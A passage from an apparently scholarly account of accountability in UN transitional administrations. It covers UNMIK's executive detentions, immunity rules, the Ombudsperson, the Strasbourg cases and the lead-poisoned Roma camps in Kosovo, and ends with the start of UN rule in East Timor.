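- there had to be some basis for believing that officials involved in the case would otherwise manipulate it.

The last condition fits a local judge who has been threatened, but it is hard to apply to three foreign judges whom UNMIK itself had appointed. The OSCE's monitors could not see why Haekkerup had intervened against them.

Haekkerup's real difficulty was probably secret intelligence. According to Human Rights Watch's *Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (2003), UNMIK later explained that it had information about the bombing but had not managed to turn it into evidence that would secure a conviction. In a small, armed society, an informant may be killed if a prosecutor reads out his statement, but letting the bombers go free puts people on the next convoy at risk. Supporters of the detention orders told IWPR that when criminals become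 stronger than the state, the state may use all its powers against them. The OSCE argued that UNMIK could adapt the courts to handle sensitive evidence. UNMIK was better placed to do this than most governments, since it wrote the law and could choose the panel.

UNMIK also argued more broadly that human rights could be limited in an emergency. A spokesperson said so in 2001, and Abraham (2003), in *The Sins of the Savior*, cites a UNMIK newsletter from that June that defended the detentions on the same ground. Human rights treaties allow such limits only if the government publicly proclaims the emergency and identifies the rights it is restricting, and if each measure is strictly necessary. UNMIK had made no such proclamation, and in March 2001 the Secretary-General had told the Security Council that the emergency phase was "largely over".

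Even a properly declared emergency would not have justified the detentions, because the right to challenge detention before a judge still applies in an emergency. The OSCE compared Kosovo with two cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In the Northern Ireland case, the court had accepted seven days of detention without an appearance before a judge, where detainees could challenge their detention from the start. In the case from south-east Turkey, during an armed conflict, it had found fourteen days too long. The bus suspects spent about nine months in custody, nearly all of it after judges had ordered their release.

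Views within the mission were divided. According to Marshall and Inglis, an internal paper from the office of the Special Representative's principal deputy presented human rights protection as the main obstacle to security in Kosovo. The OSCE replied that restricting rights was unlikely to fix the courts or improve security.

Day makes the best case for strong powers. He criticises the detentions but thinks an administrator needs full legislative and executive authority at the outset. In his view, UNMIK was wrong to start with local judges and add foreign ones a few at a time as each crisis arose. He would have begun with an international judiciary, trained local judges alongside it and then handed over to them. Judges who were hard to intimidate would then have decided who stayed in prison, which would have met the emergency without executive orders. His argument supports extensive UN power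 in 1999 much more strongly than it supports overruling international judges in 2001.

### The Detention Review Commission

Haekkerup responded to the criticism on 25 August 2001 by issuing Regulation 2001/18, which created a Detention Review Commission to examine executive orders. UNMIK promised independent judicial review in a press release.

The Special Representative directly appointed the commission's three members, apparently for three months. They came to Kosovo only for these cases. The OSCE objected that their posts depended on a man who was a party to every dispute before them, and that under European case law such a body is not an independent tribunal.

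Under the regulation, the commission could uphold a detention only if there were reasonable grounds to suspect the person of a crime and a risk that he would flee, interfere with evidence or witnesses, or offend again. These are the ordinary grounds for holding someone before trial. The Special Representative normally used an executive order after a court had applied them and ordered release, so a body he had chosen was in effect deciding the same question again.

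On 21 September 2001, after looking at secret material, the Detention Review Commission found reasonable grounds for suspicion and approved the bus bombing suspects' detention until 19 December. UNMIK announced the opinion the same day in a press release, *Detention Review Commission Supports Detention of Bus Bombing Suspects* (2001). In December the Supreme Court refused to extend the detention further. UNMIK then released the men, and the commission never met again.

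Nobody has been held to account for the bombing, one of the worst attacks on Kosovo's Serbs since the war. Police in Albania caught Ejupi in 2004, and a court in Kosovo convicted him in 2008, but the Supreme Court acquitted him the following year. The intelligence on the other three may have been right, but outsiders cannot tell because no defence lawyer ever tested it. Serbia's deputy prime minister, Nebojša Čović, blamed the lack of a conviction on ethnic bias in the courts, but Rada Trajković, a Kosovo Serb leader, said it was better to free 99 guilty people than to imprison an innocent one.

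Haekkerup's orders concerned only a handful of people. KFOR held many more on its commander's authority, usually about a hundred at Camp Bondsteel and at times nearly two hundred. Some were suspected criminals whom KFOR thought the courts could not try fairly, and others were people it considered dangerous during the fighting in southern Serbia and Macedonia. Officers, not judges, reviewed each case. Amnesty International's *The legacy of past human rights abuses* (2004) criticises a KFOR directive of October 2001 that allowed the commander to authorise long detentions without recourse to a court.

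### Immunity for an organisation that was the government

On the day he ordered Zeqiri's continued detention, Kouchner also signed UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2000/47* (2000), on the immunity of UNMIK and KFOR from being sued or prosecuted in ordinary courts. A foreign force normally negotiates its immunity with the host state. *International Security Presence in Kosovo and its Human Rights Implications* (2019) explains that KFOR did not, partly because it wanted to isolate the government in Belgrade. UNMIK and KFOR instead agreed on their own status in a joint declaration, which Kouchner turned into law, backdated to June 1999.

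| Who was immune | From what | Who could waive it |
|---|---|---|
| UNMIK and KFOR themselves, with their property and funds | Any legal process | The regulation has no procedure for this |
| The Special Representative, his deputies, the police commissioner and other senior officials he chose | Kosovo's courts, for any civil or criminal act | The UN Secretary-General |
| All UNMIK staff, including local staff | Legal process over official words and acts, and any arrest or detention | The UN Secretary-General |
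| KFOR's international personnel | Kosovo's courts, for any act, and arrest by anyone but their own state | The commander of their national contingent |

The Secretary-General had a duty to waive a staff member's immunity if he thought the immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm UNMIK's interests. The UN therefore judged whether its own interests permitted a case against its staff. Under the regulation, claims commissions were to handle claims for injury or damaged property "in the manner to be provided for", except those that arose from "operational necessity".

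UN missions have had immunities of this kind for decades. The immunities make sense because a mission is usually a guest, and a hostile government could otherwise use its police and judges to harass the staff or seize the vehicles. Local people lose some legal protection against the mission but can still sue their own government, which continues to run the courts, tax offices and prisons.

UNMIK itself governed Kosovo, so there was no host government for its immunity to guard against. In his report *Kosovo*, Gil-Robles (2002), then the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, observed that UNMIK had created the courts, controlled them and could staff them with foreign judges, so its immunity was "immunity against itself". No court could hear a case against UNMIK from a family whose house it had occupied or a man it had detained. Kosovo had no administrative tribunals either.

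Day defends part of the arrangement, arguing that states would not send staff or soldiers if biased local courts could try them. This is a serious argument for personal immunity from prosecution, but it does not explain why a panel of international judges could not review a detention order or award compensation from UNMIK's budget, since neither would put a soldier on trial.

Personal immunity also caused problems. In February 2002 an Austrian officer in the UNMIK police and two local subordinates beat an Albanian detainee for three hours and made him dig his own grave. Human Rights Watch reported that the UN lifted the officer's immunity, but Austrian authorities took him out of Kosovo and refused to send him back for trial. Gil-Robles mentions five criminal investigations of international staff that the OSCE had monitored. None established anyone's liability.

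### An Ombudsperson who could only recommend

UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2000/38* (2000) created an Ombudsperson to investigate complaints of human rights violations and abuses of authority by UNMIK or local institutions. The Special Representative appointed the Ombudsperson to two-year terms and could remove him on listed grounds, one of which was "failure in the execution of his or her functions". The Ombudsperson had to come from outside the former Yugoslavia and Albania. The first was Marek Antoni Nowicki, a Polish human rights lawyer.

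The Ombudsperson could open a case without a complaint, enter any prison, speak to detainees in private and demand documents, although the Special Representative could withhold a file by giving written reasons. After investigating, the Ombudsperson could recommend a remedy, or disciplinary or criminal proceedings. If officials ignored him, he could tell the Special Representative and make a public statement, but he could not annul a decision, release a prisoner or order compensation. He could deal with KFOR only if its commander agreed.

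In his first special report, published in April 2001, Nowicki found that Regulation 2000/47 was incompatible with recognised human rights standards, for much the same reasons that Gil-Robles gave the next year. In June he found that executive detention breached the European Convention on Human Rights, and he recommended that panels of judges, at least some of them international, review the orders. Haekkerup created the Detention Review Commission two months later. On 12 September Nowicki reported that the commission was not a court within the meaning of the Convention. Nine days later it upheld the detentions.

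Nowicki was harsher in his annual report for 2001–2002, concluding that UNMIK was not organised on democratic principles, did not follow the rule of law and did not respect important human rights norms. He thought it ironic that the UN had come to Kosovo in the name of human rights and had then removed its people from the system that protects those rights. He also complained that the public could find out almost nothing about the promised claims commissions.

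The office had some effect. Without the June report there might have been no review of the detentions, and UNMIK gave Nowicki a second term in 2002 despite his persistent criticism. But UNMIK could choose which parts of a finding to accept. Nowicki had asked for judges to review the detentions, and UNMIK set up a committee instead. Human Rights Watch reported that when people complained about UNMIK's restrictions on property sales, the Ombudsperson found that UNMIK's official replies came late or never reached his office. In February 2006, Regulation 2006/6 made the Ombudsperson a local institution and ended its power to investigate UNMIK. UNMIK then set up the Human Rights Advisory Panel in its place.

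### Behrami and Saramati

The remaining possibility was a court outside Kosovo, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention. UNMIK had made the Convention part of Kosovo's law, but the UN is not a party to it, so the court cannot hear cases against the UN. Two sets of applicants instead brought complaints against states whose soldiers served in KFOR.

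The first complaint began on 11 March 2000, when eight boys playing in the hills near Mitrovica found unexploded cluster bomblets from NATO's 1999 air campaign. One of them threw a bomblet in the air, and the explosion killed Gadaf Behrami and blinded his brother Bekir. France led KFOR's brigade in that area, and a KFOR officer accepted that the force had known about the bomblets for months but had not made them a high priority. The boys' father, Agim, applied for compensation, but a French claims office rejected his claim in 2003, saying that mine clearance had been the UN's responsibility since July 1999. He and Bekir argued in Strasbourg that French troops had failed to mark or clear a site they knew to be dangerous.

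Ruzhdi Saramati complained about his detention. UNMIK police arrested him in April 2001 on suspicion of attempted murder, and in June the Supreme Court ordered his release. In July the police phoned and asked him to collect his belongings. When he arrived they arrested him again, this time on the orders of KFOR's commander, a Norwegian general. A French general took over the command in October and kept him in custody. Whenever his lawyers asked the trial court to free him, it answered that his detention was KFOR's responsibility. The court convicted him in January 2002, and the Supreme Court quashed the conviction in October 2002. His complaint was against Norway and France; he had also named Germany but withdrew that part.

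Human Rights Watch (2007) notes that the applicants waited more than six years for a decision. In May 2007 the court's Grand Chamber, its largest formation, declared both complaints inadmissible, so it never considered whether anyone had violated their rights.

The court first found that detention fell within KFOR's mandate and the supervision of mine clearance within UNMIK's. It then held that the conduct of both was legally attributable to the UN. UNMIK's conduct was attributable because UNMIK was a subsidiary organ of the UN. KFOR's was attributable because the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and delegated only operational command. The court reasoned that the UN Charter allowed the Council to delegate such powers, that Resolution 1244 did so explicitly and in advance, that the resolution set limits, and that KFOR's leaders had to report back. It held that NATO's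 practical command of the troops did not alter this. Finally, the court held that it could not review conduct attributable to the UN, both because the UN was not a party to the Convention and because review would interfere with the Council's work for peace and security.

Many international lawyers objected, mainly to the court's test of control. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had proposed that when a state lends troops to an international organisation, their conduct belongs to whoever has *effective* control over it. Applying that test means asking who gave the order and who could have stopped it. A KFOR commander in a NATO chain of command decided to arrest Saramati, not the Security Council, which had presumably never heard of him. Under the court's test, responsibility for everything done in an operation can fall on the body that authorises it and receives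 reports on it, and not on the officers who give the orders.

The Council's control was also weaker than the court implied. KFOR's mandate is as open-ended as UNMIK's, so a single permanent member can stop the Council from taking the power back. The judges acknowledged this but did not think it decisive.

Another objection is that the court treated responsibility as something only one party could hold. A state and an international organisation can share responsibility for the same act, but the court did not explore that possibility.

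The court had assigned responsibility to the UN, which no court could try, and the UN rejected the result. France had blamed the UN for the Behrami accident, but the UN had told the court that it was not responsible because KFOR had not passed on the locations of the bomblets. In June 2008 the Secretary-General informed the Security Council that the UN's responsibility extended only as far as its effective operational control.

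The decision has a reasonable defence. The court cannot give itself jurisdiction over a body that never joined the Convention, and several governments had warned that states would hesitate to send troops on UN-authorised missions if each contributor might be held responsible in Strasbourg for a joint operation. These points explain why a court might be cautious about Kosovo, but they are less persuasive as reasons to leave detention without review by any judge, since a state can lend soldiers to a mission and still obey a release order.

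### How Al-Jedda changed the position

For a while the court applied the precedent broadly. In 2007 it rejected further complaints about KFOR and a complaint from officials whom the international High Representative in Bosnia had dismissed.

The first real limit came from a case about Iraq. British forces held Hilal Al-Jedda, a dual Iraqi and British national, in Basra without charge from October 2004 to December 2007. The British government argued that his detention was the UN's act, as in Saramati's case, because the Security Council had authorised the multinational force in Iraq. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that argument, as did the Grand Chamber in July 2011. The Grand Chamber stressed that the coalition had invaded and set up its command before the Council gave it any mandate, and found that the UN had neither effective control over the troops nor ultimate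 authority and control. It held Britain responsible for the detention and ruled that it had violated Al-Jedda's right to liberty.

The judges mentioned both tests without choosing between them, and they did not overrule the 2007 decision. They added that courts should presume the Security Council does not intend to make states breach human rights unless it uses clear language. The letters annexed to the Iraq resolution mentioned internment, yet the court still found no obligation to intern. Resolution 1244 does not mention internment, so KFOR's claim that a duty to keep Kosovo "safe and secure" included detention without a judge now looks weak.

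National courts have gone further. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for the actions of peacekeepers who had sent Bosniak men out of their compound at Srebrenica in 1995, although the soldiers were serving under the UN. It accepted that the same conduct could be attributed to both a state and the UN.

These judgments would improve Saramati's chances if he brought his case today, though a court might still attribute a KFOR commander's orders to NATO, which is not a party to the Convention either. They would not help Zeqiri challenge his detention after 18 August 2000, or help the three men from the bus case. A UN official running a UN organ signed those men's detention orders, so their detention is attributable to the UN under any test of control. Serbia cannot take the UN's place as defendant, because the Strasbourg court held in *Azemi v. Serbia* (2013) that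 Serbia had not controlled Kosovo since 1999. National courts are also unavailable. In another 2013 judgment, the Strasbourg court upheld the UN's immunity in Dutch courts against relatives of the Srebrenica victims, even though they had no other court in which to sue it.

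## Kosovo: the lead-contaminated camps and a panel that could only advise

Until June 1999 about 8,000 people lived in the Roma Mahala, a neighbourhood in southern Mitrovica. They were Roma, Ashkali and Egyptians, three minorities that outsiders often lump together as Roma. That month Albanians who saw them as collaborators with the Serbs attacked and destroyed the district. Many residents fled abroad, but 600 to 700 ended up in camps further north, under the care of the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), which then ran UNMIK's humanitarian pillar.

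UNMIK left several hundred displaced people on lead-contaminated land. This is in some ways a simpler test of its accountability than the detention cases, because UNMIK could not argue that it was keeping other people safe, as it could when it held the bus bombing suspects.

### Camps beside a lead smelter

UNHCR meant the camps to last 45 to 90 days. The three main ones, at Žitkovac, Česmin Lug and Kablare, stood near the Trepča mining complex, which had one of the largest lead smelters in Europe and landfills full of its waste. Scientists had documented lead pollution there since the 1970s. A later head of UNMIK accepted that people had known about the danger to nearby communities before the camps opened.

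Berisha and Lindstrom (2024) reconstruct what followed in *From Discrimination to Accountability*. Driton Berisha is a Roma activist from Kosovo, and Beatrice Lindstrom leads a Harvard legal team that seeks reparations for the residents. Both campaign on the case, so their judgements represent one side, but they take most of their dates and findings from the 2016 opinion of UNMIK's own Human Rights Advisory Panel.

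Lead builds up in the body, and no level of exposure is known to be safe. Children absorb it more easily than adults, and it can permanently damage their brains and nervous systems. Pregnant women can pass it to the fetus. Conditions in the camps probably made these dangers worse, because some huts had dirt floors, there was no running water to wash off the dust, and a poor diet helps the body absorb lead.

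The initial decision to put people there has a reasonable defence. In the summer of 1999 UNHCR had to house people quickly in a ruined and divided town where the displaced could not safely go home. Three months on bad land may have seemed better than no shelter. That defence weakened as the months passed, and by the end of 2000 UNMIK had enough information to know it no longer applied.

In August 2000 UNMIK shut the smelter after an environmental audit found it to be an unacceptable source of air pollution. This stopped the fumes but left the lead in the soil. That same year, the UN had soldiers tested for lead and began to protect them. Baskut Tuncak, the UN's independent expert on toxic substances, later contrasted this with the UN's treatment of the camp residents, finding that nothing was done for them until 2006 (Euronews, 2019).

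UNMIK also commissioned a study of lead in the area in 2000. The study recommended regular blood tests, treatment for children and pregnant women, environmental sampling, and moving the camp residents somewhere safer, but warned that the whole programme would cost more than UNMIK could afford. UNMIK did not release the study or pass on its main health warnings to the residents, and Berisha and Lindstrom found no sign that it followed up the recommendations over the next three years. The cost may explain why UNMIK did not carry out the whole programme, but it hardly explains why it did not tell parents to keep their children away from the dust.

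### The World Health Organization's warning

By 2004 children in the camps had black gums and trouble learning, and some residents were having convulsions. After a four-year-old girl died in Žitkovac that year, the World Health Organization (WHO) assessed the risk. It found dangerously high lead levels in the blood of most of the children and classed 80 per cent of the soil as unsafe.

Volunteers did much to arrange later tests, which often found lead levels too high for the equipment to measure. Portable blood-lead analysers of that period generally could not measure above about 65 micrograms per decilitre. Doctors at the time treated 10 as a cause for concern in a child and 70 as a medical emergency, so a child whose result exceeded the analyser's limit had at least six times the level of concern and might have needed hospital treatment at once.

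The Society for Threatened Peoples, a campaign group, took its own samples. Its *Roma in Kosovo* (2025) reports that a specialist tested the hair of 66 children and found the highest levels of heavy metals ever recorded in human hair. Hair is weaker evidence than blood because dust can contaminate it from outside, but the result is still alarming because the dust itself was toxic.

In July 2004, and again in October, the WHO told UNMIK that the damage was irreversible and called for the immediate evacuation of children and pregnant women. In 2005 Walter Kälin, the UN's expert on displaced people, asked for everyone to be moved out. UNMIK set up a task force that year, which decided that the lasting solution was to rebuild the Mahala and in the meantime moved many of the residents to Osterode, a former KFOR base.

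Osterode had better housing, but it was also close to slag heaps, and tests later found unacceptable levels of lead in its soil. The Žitkovac and Kablare camps closed in the spring of 2006. The authorities demolished Česmin Lug in 2010, and Osterode stayed open until 2012. By then the Kosovo government had been responsible for the camps for about four years.

Nobody knows how many people the lead killed. Four complainants to the panel said that relatives had died of lead poisoning in the camps, and Berisha and Lindstrom write of numerous suspected deaths. With so little systematic testing, it is hard to prove the cause of any one death.

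### How UNMIK came to have a Human Rights Advisory Panel

The residents had almost nowhere to take a complaint. UNMIK was immune in Kosovo's courts, and in 2006 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it lacked jurisdiction over a case brought on behalf of 184 residents. The same year, the Ombudsperson lost the power to investigate UNMIK, and Human Rights Watch said people in Kosovo had thereby lost one of their main means of redress against the mission.

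Lawyers in the Council of Europe had seen the gap some time before. In 2004 its advisory body on constitutional law, the Venice Commission, considered three ways of filling it:

- a human rights court for Kosovo, whose judgments would bind UNMIK;
- an extension of the Strasbourg court's jurisdiction to cover UNMIK;
- a panel of independent experts who would give advisory opinions.

The commission acknowledged that a panel would not offer the same guarantees as a court. It expected UNMIK to make up for this by promising to accept the panel's findings. The Special Representative would depart from them only if he personally found extraordinary reasons to do so, and would publish those reasons promptly.

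UNMIK chose the panel, the option that restricted it least. Regulation 2006/12, of March 2006, created the panel but did not include the commitment the Venice Commission had expected. The Human Rights Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2008* acknowledges that the panel's role differed from the one the commission had proposed. The panel could decide whether UNMIK had violated someone's rights and make public recommendations, but the Special Representative decided what to do about them.

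The president of the European Court of Human Rights nominated the panel's three members, and the Special Representative appointed them. This was better than the arrangement for the Detention Review Commission, whose members the Special Representative had simply picked. Marek Antoni Nowicki, the former Ombudsperson, became the presiding member. By 2010 he sat with Paul Lemmens, a Belgian jurist, and Christine Chinkin, a British professor of international law. Françoise Tulkens, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, later replaced Lemmens.

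The panel's members followed published rules, could hold hearings and call witnesses, and worked much as judges do. They could not compel UNMIK to take part or hand over evidence. They could deal only with violations that occurred or continued after 23 April 2005, so they could not examine the first six years of UN government in their own right. KFOR was outside their remit. Even so, the Human Rights Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2009* (2010) points out that no other UN field mission had anything comparable.

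### A complaint that two UN bodies would not hear

The camp residents first tried the UN's third-party claims process, through which people outside the organisation can ask it for compensation. The process is based on a 1946 treaty, which gives the UN immunity from lawsuits and in return requires it to provide a way to settle disputes "of a private law character", such as those over a car crash or an unpaid bill. The UN's Office of Legal Affairs in New York, or a local claims board, decides whether to pay. The General Assembly's 1998 rules cap injury awards at 50,000 dollars and cover only financial losses, not pain and suffering. Amnesty International observes that these rules did not oblige UNMIK to pay compensation for a human rights violation.

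The American lawyer Dianne Post filed the residents' first claims in 2006, and a British law firm later filed for 846 people. When the lawyers asked about progress, UN officials replied that they were still reviewing a complex matter.

In July 2008, with those claims unanswered, 143 people complained to the panel in N.M. and Others v. UNMIK (138 of them remained at the end). They argued that UNMIK had placed them on land it knew to be contaminated, kept the health risks from them, and failed to provide treatment or move them. UNMIK objected that the claims process had to finish first. The panel disagreed and in June 2009 accepted part of the complaint for examination.

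UNMIK then changed the panel's rules. On 17 October 2009 the Special Representative issued Administrative Direction 2009/1, an order on how to apply the regulation that had created the panel. He could do this without anyone's agreement. The direction, which also applied to cases already under way, allowed UNMIK to challenge the admissibility of a complaint at any stage, even after the panel had accepted it. It required the panel to reject any complaint that was, or might later become, a matter for the UN claims process. It also set a deadline of 31 March 2010 for new complaints.

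Parts of the direction have an ordinary justification. International courts, including the Strasbourg court, commonly require people to try other remedies first. By late 2009 UNMIK had stopped governing most of Kosovo, so it had some reason to close the list of complaints against it. But the usual rule applies only where the other remedy has a realistic chance of working, and it lets people return if that remedy fails. Under the direction, the mere possibility of a claim in New York was enough to exclude a complaint, and anyone whose claim failed after March 2010 could not file again because the deadline had passed.

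The camp residents were soon in that position. On 31 March 2010, the last day for new complaints, the Human Rights Advisory Panel applied the new rule in *N.M. and Others against UNMIK* and declared the complaint inadmissible.

The Office of Legal Affairs answered after five years, on 25 July 2011, with a two-page letter refusing to receive the claims. It wrote that they amounted to a review of how UNMIK had performed its mandate and so did not have a private law character.

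That reasoning makes some sense for an ordinary peacekeeping mission, since the UN cannot pay damages to everyone who thinks it should have deployed more troops, and a claims office is a poor place to argue about policy. But UNMIK's mandate was to govern, so nearly everything it did to people in Kosovo could count as performing its mandate. On this reading, people can claim less from the UN the more fully it governs them. The UN used similar reasoning in 2013 to refuse compensation to victims of the cholera epidemic in Haiti, in a case Lindstrom also worked on.

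UNMIK had kept the complaint from the panel because it might belong in the claims process, but it was then rejected there as a complaint about how UNMIK governed. In June 2012 the panel reopened the case over UNMIK's objection, citing basic notions of justice. UNMIK did not supply the documents about the camps that the panel requested, so the members had to rely heavily on published studies and the complainants' own material, including blood tests that Roma activists had arranged when the authorities were not testing regularly.

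### The protesters killed in February 2007

The 2009 direction also stopped a case about two deaths. On 10 February 2007 supporters of Vetëvendosje, a movement that wanted unconditional independence, demonstrated in Pristina against Martti Ahtisaari's plan for supervised independence. Romanian police serving in UNMIK fired rubber bullets at the crowd, killing Mon Balaj and Arben Xheladini and seriously injuring others. An international prosecutor later concluded that Romanian officers had fired the fatal shots without justification, but could not establish which officers, and Romania had already brought home the men most likely to know.

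Relatives of the dead men and two of the injured complained to the panel, which admitted the case and planned a public hearing for 2009. UNMIK objected to the hearing and then issued the direction. In March 2010 the panel declared this complaint inadmissible too, because the families could in principle ask the UN for money. But the families also wanted to know who had fired and whether a commander had given the order, which the claims process could not investigate.

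The panel later reopened this case as well and gave its opinion in March 2015, eight years after the deaths. Amnesty International welcomed it as a step towards justice for the families and survivors. No court has tried anyone for the killings.

It is hard to prove that UNMIK wrote the direction to stop these two cases, since the rule was general and the mission was winding down. But UNMIK was the defendant in both, it had failed to keep the lead case out under the old rules, and the new rule settled both in its favour. An honest administrator in that position would have had good reason to exempt cases already before the panel.

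### The opinion of February 2016

The panel adopted its opinion in the lead case on 26 February 2016. According to a summary from the secretariat of the Human Rights Advisory Panel (2016), about half the complainants had been children when they filed, and at least 13 women had given birth in the camps. The panel found that UNMIK had violated the complainants' rights to life, health, adequate housing, and respect for private and family life, as well as their right to be free from inhuman and degrading treatment. It held UNMIK responsible for irreversibly damaging the life, health and prospects of those who grew up in the camps.

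UNMIK had tried to put part of the responsibility on the residents. Its head referred to their "unhealthy or risky lifestyles" and to the smelting of scrap metal in the camps. Smelting scrap does release lead, but the WHO had identified Trepča as the main source. UNMIK banned smelting in the camps and asked the police to enforce the ban, but then found that smelting was not an offence in Kosovo. UNMIK could have made it one with the Special Representative's signature, though a ban would not have dealt with the contaminated soil.

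The panel also found discrimination. Under the test it applied, complainants who could show that an authority had treated them worse than others in a similar position did not have to prove a racist motive. The authority then had to justify the difference. The complainants gave two comparisons:

- By July 2005 the authorities had rebuilt nearly all the homes that rioters had damaged in March 2004. The Mahala, destroyed in 1999, was still uninhabitable.
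- UNMIK had moved and compensated about 1,000 Albanians from the village of Hade, which faced a different environmental emergency.

The comparisons are imperfect because governments had been eager to pay for repairs after the riots and each site had its own problems with land and money. But UNMIK did not offer a convincing explanation based on these differences. It argued, among other things, that Roma had historically lived in poor conditions and that it should not be held responsible for those conditions continuing. The panel called this argument "discriminatory and debasing" and concluded that stereotypes, more than scientific evidence, might have driven UNMIK's inadequate response.

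The panel made nine recommendations. The main ones were that UNMIK should publicly acknowledge its failure, apologise to the complainants and their families, and take steps towards paying adequate compensation.

### Regret and a trust fund

Zahir Tanin, an Afghan diplomat who had become Special Representative in 2015, replied on 28 April 2016. According to an UNMIK press release (2016), he expressed "regret regarding the adverse health conditions" the complainants had suffered and was carefully examining the panel's finding that UNMIK had broken human rights standards. He had referred the question of compensation to UN headquarters. Berisha and Lindstrom add that his decision treated compensation as already assessed in the claims process. In fact, the claims office had declined to consider it.

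Tanin had not run the camps, and he could not have paid 138 people on his own authority because he did not control UNMIK's budget. An apology would not have required money. Senior officials in New York drafted a statement in which the UN would "sincerely apologize", but Ban Ki-moon left office at the end of 2016 without issuing it.

In May 2017 his successor, António Guterres, expressed regret for the suffering, without accepting responsibility, and announced a trust fund. According to UN Peacekeeping, the fund was to pay for community projects in health services, economic development and other areas, mainly in Mitrovica and Leposavić, to benefit the Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian communities more broadly. A UN spokesperson told Prishtina Insight that the aim was to raise about 5 million dollars and give the victims "meaningful redress".

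Projects of this kind could reach former residents who had never joined the complaint, and a clinic may help a sick child for longer than a single payment would. But the families had more immediate needs. When Human Rights Watch (2017) interviewed them that year, some parents could not afford medicine or healthy food for their children. The UN had not consulted the victims or their lawyers about the design of the fund, and it could spend the money on people who had never lived in a camp.

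The fund also depended on voluntary contributions from governments, and by March 2019 none had given anything, as Tuncak noted in UN News' *UN must provide redress for minorities placed in toxic Kosovo camps* (2019). It later received a single contribution of 10,000 dollars, 0.2 percent of its target. The fund was not meant to make individual payments to the 138 complainants or anyone else.

Several states, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom, later supported the call for reparations. Eight years after the opinion, Civil Rights Defenders' open letter *The situation of lead-poisoned Roma communities in Mitrovica, Kosovo, must be resolved* still described the fund as largely unfunded. In April 2025 the Society for Threatened Peoples reported that many survivors were ill and poor, and that the UN had not responded to calls for an apology or compensation. As of late 2026, the UN does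 not appear to have paid or apologised.

### "Total failure"

The lead case had an unusual subject, but the panel found against UNMIK in most of its other cases too. It closed 527 cases, according to bne IntelliNews, and found violations in 83 of the last 88. Berisha and Lindstrom count 355 cases, about two thirds of the total, in which it held UNMIK responsible. Relatives of people who had disappeared or been killed around 1999 brought many of these cases because UNMIK's police had not investigated properly. The high share therefore partly reflects one failure repeated hundreds of times. The panel also knew of many more people who wanted to complain but had missed the March 2010 deadline.

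Members of the Human Rights Advisory Panel had been reporting for years that their opinions had little effect. The panel's *Annual Report 2012* named the lack of will within the UN to compensate victims as its most serious unresolved problem. According to Klan Kosova's *UNMIK’s total failure* (2016), the panel's final report, of June 2016, declared the whole process a "total failure" and said that UNMIK had victimised the complainants twice, first through the original violations and then by letting them put their hope in the panel. By Berisha and Lindstrom's account, UNMIK had not followed the panel's recommendations in any of the 355 cases.

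UNMIK replied that the panel was an advisory body, not a tribunal. In the *SRSG's statement to the press* of July 2016, Tanin thanked the members for their work in difficult conditions and cited the panel's creation as evidence of the mission's commitment to human rights. He had a point, since no other UN mission had agreed to let independent jurists examine complaints against it and publish their findings. Without the panel there would be no official finding about the camps, and campaigners would have much less to use against the UN today. But UNMIK had chosen an advisory body over a court, so the panel's lack of binding power cannot excuse UNMIK for ignoring it. The Venice Commission had accepted the weaker design because it expected that UNMIK would normally comply.

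The lack of a vote does not fully explain what happened in the camps, because elected governments also let people be poisoned. In 2014 Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply while an unelected manager appointed by the state governor was running the city, and the new water drew lead out of the old pipes. Residents could sue, however, and in 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement of about 626 million dollars. The money was slow to reach them and did not undo the harm, but the officials responsible could not end the case by changing the court's rules.

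The Albanian judges of 1999 and the rioters of 2004 had put pressure on UNMIK without a court. The families in the camps were few, poor and politically weak, and UNMIK did not need their labour or fear their anger. They could not compel it to act, although it had known since 2000 that the ground was poisoning them.

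## East Timor: from sole UN rule to shared government and independence

The East Timorese had far more influence over their UN administrator than the families in the Mitrovica camps had over theirs. They had already voted for independence, the Security Council supported it, and the UN could not govern for long without their leaders.

### The vote of August 1999 and Resolution 1272

On 30 August 1999 the UN asked voters in East Timor whether they accepted special autonomy within Indonesia. If they rejected it, the territory would separate from Indonesia and move towards independence. *Independence for East Timor* (Black) puts turnout above 98 per cent. *O legado e as lições da Administração Transitória das Nações Unidas* (Gorjão, 2004), a Portuguese study of the UN's rule, reports that 78.5 per cent voted against autonomy.

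Timorese militias opposed to independence, backed by the Indonesian army, retaliated at once. Gorjão estimates that around 1,500 people died and about 250,000 became refugees, most of them forced by the militias into Indonesian West Timor. Black estimates that the militias destroyed three quarters of the territory's buildings. In mid-September the Security Council authorised INTERFET, a multinational force led by Australia, and most of the militias left when it arrived. The Indonesian officials who had run the schools, courts and power stations left too.

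On 25 October 1999 the Council adopted Resolution 1272, which created UNTAET and gave it full power to govern, including authority over the courts. The mission could have up to 8,950 troops, 200 military observers and 1,640 police. Its initial mandate ran to 31 January 2001. The Council extended it to 31 January 2002, and then to 20 May 2002, the date of independence.

These expiry dates gave the Council the control it lacked in Kosovo. When it renewed the mandate in January 2001, it asked the Special Representative to keep delegating authority to the East Timorese until he had transferred all of it.

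### A goal that nobody disputed

Chesterman describes independence as a clear and uncontroversial aim, and thinks having such an aim helped to contain frustration with the mission's slowness. People who disliked UNTAET could at least see when it would leave and what would replace it. Transferring power to the East Timorese only brought forward an independence that everyone had accepted, whereas in Kosovo a transfer risked prejudging a status that was still undecided. Indonesia had accepted independence too, and in October 1999 its highest assembly endorsed the result of the vote.

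The agreed goal also made sole UN rule harder to justify. UNTAET did not have to keep two hostile communities apart or avoid prejudging a settlement, and the National Council of Timorese Resistance (CNRT), a coalition of Timorese parties that had opposed Indonesian rule, expected to take part in government. Its leader was Xanana Gusmão, a guerrilla commander whom Indonesia had released from detention that September.

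On 19 October 1999 Gusmão sent the UN a plan for a transitional council that would give Timorese a share in government. Jarat Chopra, a British academic who became UNTAET's head of district administration, called the plan relatively modest and wrote that the UN ignored it completely. Gorjão quotes Chopra's account that UN planners showed the CNRT the mission's organisation chart but not its staffing table, which embarrassingly included no Timorese.

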